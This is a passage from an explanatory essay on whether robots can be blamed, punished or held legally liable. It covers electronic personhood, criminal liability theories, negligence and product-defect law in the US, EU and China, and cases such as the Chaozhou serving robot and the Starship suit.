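Gogoshin concedes that something is missing when people blame a robot, because it cannot feel guilty and nobody can forgive it. Gogoshin calls this a "blame vacuum" and recommends institutions that take responsibility on behalf of those who cannot, both robots and the many people who are in no position to make amends. Such an institution could apologise to Ana and support her. She might be glad of that, but people, not the robot, would be answering to her.

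### Whether punishing a machine makes sense

Sparrow excludes the machine as a culprit because he thinks only something that can suffer can be punished. He accepts that a sophisticated weapon might have desires, and that people could frustrate them by confining or destroying it, but he thinks this is not enough. The suffering has to matter to those who inflict it, so that if they found out the weapon was innocent, they would feel they had done it a serious wrong. If engineers built weapons that could suffer in that way, there would be little point in sending them to war to spare human soldiers. Véliz agrees that punishing a robot is "mere staging", because locking it in a cell takes away a freedom it does not value.

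The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies by describing future military robots that feel no pain but respond to moral criticism. These robots would have what the essay calls *machine guilt*, an internal state that represents that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that makes the robot revise its view of which actions are acceptable. The essay concedes that treatment that doesn't harm its target may not strictly be punishment. It instead considers whether people would have reason to treat a robot in the same ways, such as by disabling or destroying it in a way that condemns what it did.

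Deterrence is one possible reason to punish a robot. If the shop publicly scrapped the robot that pushed Ana, other robots of the same model would go on pushing people unless engineers had designed them to learn from the example. If engineers can do that, they can send out an update without scrapping anything. The threat of losing an expensive machine might deter the shop, but that would be punishing the shop.

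Reform is a better fit, because retraining can change what a robot does. Gogoshin suggests that a robot could learn from people's disapproval much as children do. Here too, correction would achieve everything that punishment would. The Gradient's essay allows near its end that designers could make robots revise themselves as soon as somebody told them they had done wrong. It argues that nothing would be lost, because if people accept the pain of human punishment only because they cannot get its good effects otherwise, they should be pleased to get those effects from a robot painlessly. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer will not accept this, but the essay treats a wish to hurt for its own sake as a fault in the way people punish each other, not as a reason to exclude robots from punishment.

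Expressing condemnation is different because it is meant for the victim and the public as well as the offender. Sparrow demands that someone answer for enemy deaths. In response, the essay argues that an army that punished its robots for war crimes would show that it took those deaths seriously. People may be ready to accept this to some degree. In an experiment the essay describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly told participants that they had found only five items in a game and so had not won. Afterwards, 65 percent of them held it at least somewhat accountable, while none said the same of a vending machine.

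But condemnation convinces people partly because somebody has to give something up. A shop that scrapped a robot it was about to replace would show Ana very little about how seriously it took her injury. It might even use the gesture to avoid discussing its own decision to let the robot work among staff. An apology from the manager who made that decision would mean more to her.

Courtenage points out that people punish companies, which cannot suffer either. This shows that a penalty can be worthwhile without hurting its target. But a fine works because the company's owners lose money and its managers fear for their jobs. If nobody connected with a robot minded what happened to it, punishing the robot would not work in this way.

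### What the machine's objective adds

In Sparrow's story, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The Gradient's essay distinguishes a version in which the aircraft fails to register that all of them have surrendered from one in which it registers the surrender and attacks anyway, because enemy troops had recently used a false surrender to kill soldiers on its side. A human pilot might be innocent in the first version and would be guilty of a war crime in the second. Film of the bombing could look the same in both, so before anyone could blame the aircraft for deliberately killing men who had surrendered, they would have to know what it had registered and what it was trying to do.

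The robot's objective also affects what kind of blame would apply. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who distinguishes ill will (acting for sinister reasons) from a lack of good will (paying too little attention to moral reasons). A person with the priorities of the hostile warehouse robot, which gained points for hitting the worker, would show ill will. A person with the priorities of the indifferent robot would show a lack of good will, as would a person with those of the "careful" robot, which counted a collision as no worse than three seconds of delay.

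However well investigators establish the objective, it bears on only some of the conditions for responsibility.

| Condition | What investigators might establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The robot would have acted differently if the facts had been different | Whether it could have questioned its own objective |
| Understanding of moral reasons | It avoids harming people even in ways that its training never covered | Whether it does so because harming them is wrong |
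| Feeling | An objective alone shows nothing about this | Whether the robot has any experiences |
| Ownership of values | Who chose the objective, or how the robot came to learn it | Whether an objective with that history can be the robot's own |

Identifying a machine's objective does not settle whether the machine is morally responsible. The objective of the crash-seeking car from the simulated intersection is clear because its designers wrote it down. But the car is a small program with no understanding of what a collision does to anyone, so knowing its objective gives no reason to blame it.

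Some kinds of blame do not depend on the agent's objective. A man who swings a ladder in a crowded shop without looking is at fault if he hits someone, whether he meant to change a light bulb or steal from the till. A robot could be at fault in this way only if it had a duty of care that it could understand.

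## Whether the law can hold a machine liable

A legislature could make a robot liable even if the robot understands nothing about what it does. *Legal personality* is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which allows the holder to own property, make contracts and defend a lawsuit. Legislatures and courts grant it for practical reasons and do not require the recipient to have a mind. A company, for example, becomes a legal person when an official registers it. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament granted legal personality to the Whanganui River and arranged for two people to act on the river's behalf.

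Granting legal personhood can change who pays. In the 1890s Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he owned 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him cover its debts. The House of Lords ruled in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) that he did not have to, because the company was a separate person.

If the shop robot that pushed Ana were a legal person, she could sue it for her broken wrist, but she might not get any money.

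### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots and civil law. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic person", which would make them responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

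More than 150 experts objected to legal personality for robots in a 2018 open letter, arguing that the idea overestimated what robots could do. In 2019, a group of lawyers advising the Commission concluded that liability rules did not need it, because the risks of even a fully autonomous machine can generally be traced to people or companies. The Parliament also dropped the idea in its next resolution on liability, in October 2020, which described AI systems as having neither legal personality nor human conscience. No EU law has given a machine legal personality.

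Under the proposal, injured people would always have had someone to sue and a fund to compensate them. Suppose every shop robot had to hold $100,000 in its own account. Ana could claim on it by showing that the robot had broken her wrist, without finding out whether the sensor supplier, the software company or the shop was at fault. She could claim even if the maker had gone out of business.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests that responsibility could extend to AI agents themselves, because fault is hard to trace in software that is assembled from parts owned by several people and behaves differently from one request to the next. On this account, whoever receives an instruction or a suggestion, and is able to refuse it, is responsible for acting on it. The law might treat an AI agent as an artefact at first, later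 as a minor, and eventually as a responsible individual. But Burgess also gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for it, so an injured person would already have someone to sue. A legislature can make the owner pay even if tracing a decision through the software is impractical.

The main objection is that robots earn no wages, so people have to supply the money. If Ana's losses come to $250,000 and the robot is the only defendant, she is $150,000 short, and the shop and the maker don't have to cover the difference. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that companies could use electronic persons to shield themselves in this way. If Ana can sue the shop and the maker for the rest, the robot's account is a kind of insurance, which doesn't require the robot to be a legal person. Arizona already requires at least $100,000 of insurance on each delivery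 robot, according to a lawyer whom KYMA interviewed.

Supporters can answer that companies also have no assets until somebody puts money into them, and that legislatures deal with this by requiring capital or insurance. A robot with a large enough fund could fully compensate everyone it harmed. Even then, the maker could lose no more than it had paid into the fund, so it would have less reason to prevent the most expensive accidents.

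A legal system can also let people sue an object without making it a legal person. Under maritime law, someone with a claim arising from a ship's operation can often have the ship seized and sold. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship, the Malek Adhel, because its captain had attacked other vessels, even though its owners knew nothing about the attacks. Such a claim can bring in only as much as the object is worth, and selling a used delivery robot would not raise enough to compensate someone for a fractured spine.

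In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that advises on law reform, published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. In it, the Commission raised legal personality for AI systems as a potentially radical option for cases where nobody would otherwise be liable for what a system did. It made no recommendation, and a robot is still property in English law.

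Some American states have ruled out machine liability in advance. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws do not settle who pays for an injury, but a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by making an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes.

### Duties without personality

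A legal person usually has rights as well as duties, but a legislature could give a machine only duties. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). Their AI agents would be "legal actors" that had to obey certain laws but owned nothing and could not sue anyone. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break those laws, even when a user orders them to, and regulators could require proof of this before an agent was used for sensitive work.

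This could help Ana because an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was wrongful. A robot with no duties cannot commit a wrong, so the shop cannot be liable on this basis. If the law gave the robot a duty not to push people, the shop might have to pay for the breach even if no human had been careless. The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner has proposed a similar rule, under which someone who uses autonomous software is liable for its wrongful decisions as they would be for a human assistant's.

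The wording of the duty would determine how much the robot's objective mattered. A court could apply "do not push people" by watching the video, but to apply "do not deliberately push people" it would have to decide what the push was for, which would require the kind of evidence that soid or an intention-quotient provides. The broader rule, "do not push people", is cheaper to enforce and compensates more victims. A legislature could get much the same result by making the shop liable for whatever its robot does, which would avoid arguments about whether a machine can have a duty.

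### Prosecuting a robot

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that a machine could itself be guilty of a crime. The article opens with the death of Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki factory in Japan in 1981. According to Hallevy, the robot identified Urada as a threat to its mission and calculated that the most efficient way to remove him was to push him into another machine.

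Press reports from 1981 describe a more ordinary accident. Urada had climbed over a safety fence to work on the robot and apparently knocked its switch, and the robot's arm pinned him against a gear-making machine. Industrial arms of that time mostly repeated stored movements, so somebody almost certainly read the "mission" and the "threat" into the movement later. A court that convicted the robot on the basis of that story would have attributed to it an intention it did not have.

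A crime normally requires a guilty act and a guilty mind. Hallevy would count any movement that the machine itself controls as the act. An investigator could often check a log to see whether the shop robot's planner ordered the push, which would count, or a short circuit jerked the arm, which would not. The Model Penal Code similarly excludes people's reflexes and convulsions, but it does so because they are not a product of the person's "effort or determination". It is unclear whether a motor command is a product of either.

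The guilty mind is harder to establish. Hallevy defines knowledge as receiving and processing sensory data, and intent as having a goal and acting to reach it. By that standard, the shop robot knowingly and intentionally pushed Ana, but a burglar alarm also knows that someone has opened a window. The Code's definitions of purpose, knowledge and recklessness all include awareness, which Hallevy's definitions leave out. Some minor offences, such as speeding in many places, require no guilty mind, so a legislature could create an offence that a robot could commit. It would still have to decide what purpose a conviction would serve, since punishment does little to a machine.

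The law would also have to identify the defendant. If a thousand robots run the same policy and one of them pushes Ana, the guilty party could be that robot's body, its copy of the software, or the software they all share. Punishing the shared software would mean withdrawing it from all thousand robots, which is a product recall that regulators can order without a trial.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) is a more cautious defence of the idea. It focuses on what Abbott and Sarch call hard AI crimes, where a machine does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but no human is guilty of anything. They argue that convicting the machine would be coherent, because courts already convict companies and could define a functional equivalent of purpose for a program that sticks to a plan. Yet they recommend against it because they think the disadvantages outweigh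 the benefits. They would prefer a rule that each such system has a designated responsible person, with modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people.

Prosecutors do charge people and companies. The operator in Uber's fatal 2018 crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report about the San Francisco crash, not for its taxi dragging a woman along the road. In China, the Supreme People's Court issued a model case in February 2026 to guide other judges. The newspaper report *临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* (刘, 2026) explains the case's rule that someone who turns on a driver-assistance system is still the driver.

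### Who pays for an injury now

A robot cannot be a defendant, so injured people look for a person or company to sue instead. Cortright (2026) reports in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* that a New Jersey man who says a robot hit him on his bicycle plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company.

Because Ana was hurt at work, workers' compensation insurance in most American states would pay her medical bills and part of her lost wages regardless of who was at fault, so the insurer would have no reason to ask what the robot was trying to do. In return for this coverage, she generally could not sue her employer for negligence, but she could still sue the robot's maker for negligence or for selling a defective product.

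In a defect claim, the robot's objective can help Ana because it suggests what the company should have built instead. Many American courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The alternative is to add a penalty for pushing people if the reward function had none, or to make the training more varied if the robot had learned to treat people as movable boxes. Both robots are defective, and a court could conclude this from the push alone if a safe shop robot would obviously have waited.

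A negligence claim concerns what people did in the light of what they could foresee. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a company's delivery robots make five million trips a year, and the company should expect them to back into one person per million trips, with an average loss of $80,000 per injury. The expected loss is 5 × $80,000 = $400,000 a year. If rear sensors that would prevent these injuries cost $120,000 a year, leaving them out is negligent. If the company could reasonably have expected only one such injury per ten million trips, the expected loss would be $40,000 a year, and leaving the sensors out would be reasonable.

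The formula has no term for the robot's objective, but tests that revealed a dangerous learned goal would matter because they would raise P, the risk that the company should have known about.

In the second version of the example, someone still gets hurt about once every two years, and that person gets no compensation under negligence law. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for such claims if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents pose to other people. Negligence is adequate for deterring careless companies, but strict liability or insurance works better for compensating everyone whom a useful but imperfect robot injures.

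Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company that sold Matthias's robot dog could therefore not escape liability by arguing that the dog had taught itself to gallop. It could still present evidence about causation, other people's fault, and what was foreseeable. Against a negligence claim, it could still argue that nobody could have known the dog would learn to run at children, so the company's knowledge of the dog's learned goal would still be in dispute.

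### Europe's new rules on defective products

EU member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it is due to apply to products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules will still cover older products. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A maker that controls a robot's software through updates remains liable for defects those updates introduce.

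The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the maker usually holds the evidence. The directive addresses this by letting courts order disclosure and by setting out presumptions that ease the burden of proof.

Suppose a new model of the shop robot breaks the wrist of a worker in Lyon. Her video and medical report make her claim plausible, so a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court may also require the maker to present complicated data in an understandable form. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury,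 or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

The maker may have handed over everything, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the worker only has to show that a defect, or its connection with her injury, is likely, and the court can then presume it. The maker may try to rebut any of these presumptions, and it is best placed to rerun the program or probe the network. An unreadable objective is therefore less of an obstacle for the worker than it would be if she bore the whole burden of proof.

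Makers are still generally not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence suits robots with learned policies rather well, because a maker might argue that no known test would have revealed a goal that had formed by accident in training. Each advance in testing such policies makes that harder to argue, and member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances.

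The directive covers makers, importers and sometimes sellers, but not a shop that merely uses a robot. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in claims over harm caused by AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so claims against careless users depend on each country's own law.

### China's guidance to its courts

China has no general AI statute. Its courts had sometimes reached different results in similar disputes (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*). On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion to guide them. Under article 3, liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). To judge fault, courts consider how autonomous the AI was, what precautions its developers took and could have taken, and how far its users could foresee and control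 the harm.

Matthias treats control and foresight as requirements that a person either meets or fails. A Chinese court instead weighs the degree of each, so a user with slight control over a robot may bear a small share of the fault.

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court applied a test of fault and held that a chatbot's provider was not liable for false information the chatbot had generated, which left the user without compensation. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations* (2026), the provider had used the industry's common methods for improving accuracy and had warned users about errors. Chinese press reports add that the chatbot had promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that this promise bound nobody, because an AI program is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise.

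Robots that injure people can fall under stricter rules. According to 人民日报's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), a report on injuries caused by robots, Article 9 makes producers and sellers liable when a defective AI product causes damage, and Article 17 lets people ask the court to collect evidence they cannot obtain themselves for objective reasons. The court can also collect this evidence on its own initiative when necessary. 程 (2026) explains in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that if a company refuses without good reason to hand over its records, the court may accept the other side's claim that the records are unfavourable to the company.

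The opinion has more specific rules for cars, and a draft revision of the road traffic law covers penalties, but neither makes the car a defendant. 刘 reports that courts can require makers, sellers and operators to provide true and complete records of what an automated or assisted driving system did. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver combine to cause an injury, the victim can claim against the driver and the maker or seller together. The draft revision, which went to China's legislature for a first reading on 25 August 2026, would punish the maker or importer when an automated car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself.

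The drafters wanted this pressure on companies. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the courts' own newspaper, 人民法院报, reports that they wanted to curb developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. How much the evidence rules help will depend on how often judges use them.

### The serving robot in Chaozhou

In March 2024, a serving robot knocked down a child under four who was running around a restaurant in Chaozhou, in southern China, and cut the child's left eyebrow. The restaurant paid some of the medical costs and waived the bill, but it and the family could not agree on compensation. The family sued the restaurant for a little over 10,000 yuan, arguing that it had put up no safety signs and not done enough to protect customers. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch her child.

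The court found that the restaurant had not shown that it met its duty to keep customers safe. It also found that the child's guardian had been careless, so it ordered the restaurant to bear half of the loss.

In 人民日报's account, the court based its judgment on what the people did. Under China's Civil Code, a business open to the public must protect the safety of those on its premises, whether the hazard is a robot or a wet floor. The robot was presumably trying to reach a table. It may have failed to detect the child, or detected the child and braked too late. Either way, the restaurant should have kept the robot's route away from running children. The judge later advised restaurants to put up clear warnings, plan the robot's route sensibly, inspect the robot regularly, train the staff and tell customers where it goes.

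The size of the claim helps explain why nobody investigated further. If the court accepted the whole amount, half would be about 5,000 yuan, or roughly $700, and an expert examination of the robot's program would probably have cost far more.

If the family had sued the manufacturer, the reason for the collision would have mattered more. They would have needed to show a defect, and a robot that drives into a small child looks defective unless something else explains the collision, such as the child darting out too late for any robot to stop. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted in 人民日报, says victims struggle to prove what caused an injury because companies hold the operating logs and core technical data. Zheng suggests shifting some of the burden of proof in such cases. Zheng also argues that a robot cannot itself be liable and that responsibility must not end with the machine.

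Two other accidents in China raised the question of who was giving the commands. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot drove into a glass panel, and the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. The organisers reported that a staff member had pressed the forward key instead of the reverse key. The manufacturer said the robot's face cover was open, which had switched off its obstacle sensors. In June 2026, a robot dog hit a two-year-old girl outside a shop in Wuhan, and her family says another child was controlling it. Under the Civil Code, a third person who causes an injury is liable for it, and a business that failed to keep people safe has supplementary liability. Knowing the active command is useful in these cases because it helps identify the person who gave it.

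### The suit against Starship

Trudy Perez's suit over the delivery robot that backed into her in Tempe is still pending. Unlike the family in Chaozhou, she sued the company that built and operated the robot, for both strict product liability and negligence. The reason the robot reversed could therefore become part of the case, but the garage video is consistent with several reasons.

| Why the robot reversed | Product liability claim | Negligence claim |
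|---|---|---|
| A remote operator steered it into her | Weak, unless the operator's controls or camera view were defective | Strong if the operator did not look, and Starship would normally answer for its employee |
| Its sensors missed her | Strong if a safer sensor layout was feasible | Strong if Starship knew of the blind spot or should have found it |
| It detected her, but its program gave hitting her little weight | Strong, because a safer program was feasible | Strong if testing had shown this or would have |
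| It detected her and was avoiding a worse collision | Weak if no safer movement was possible | Weak, unless someone carelessly created the danger |

Any of the explanations in the first three rows would make Starship liable, so Perez may not have to prove which one is true. She could show that a robot with a working rear sensor, a sensible program and an attentive operator does not back into a pedestrian, and leave the company to explain why this one did.

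Starship has possible defenses that do not depend on the robot's objective. Strict product liability applies mainly to companies that put products on the market, and Starship could argue that it was providing a delivery service and had not sold this robot. On the negligence claim, the company might argue that Perez should not have stepped behind the robot. An Arizona jury can reduce an award by the injured person's share of the fault, much as the court in Chaozhou did.

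The robot's learned behaviour would matter most if Perez asked for punitive damages, which Arizona courts allow only when a defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk of serious harm. She would need evidence beyond the robot's program, such as an internal report, that people at Starship knew of the danger and kept the robots running. American courts let each side demand such documents and data from the other before trial, but a company may deny having them, as in the dispute over crash data in Benavides v. Tesla.
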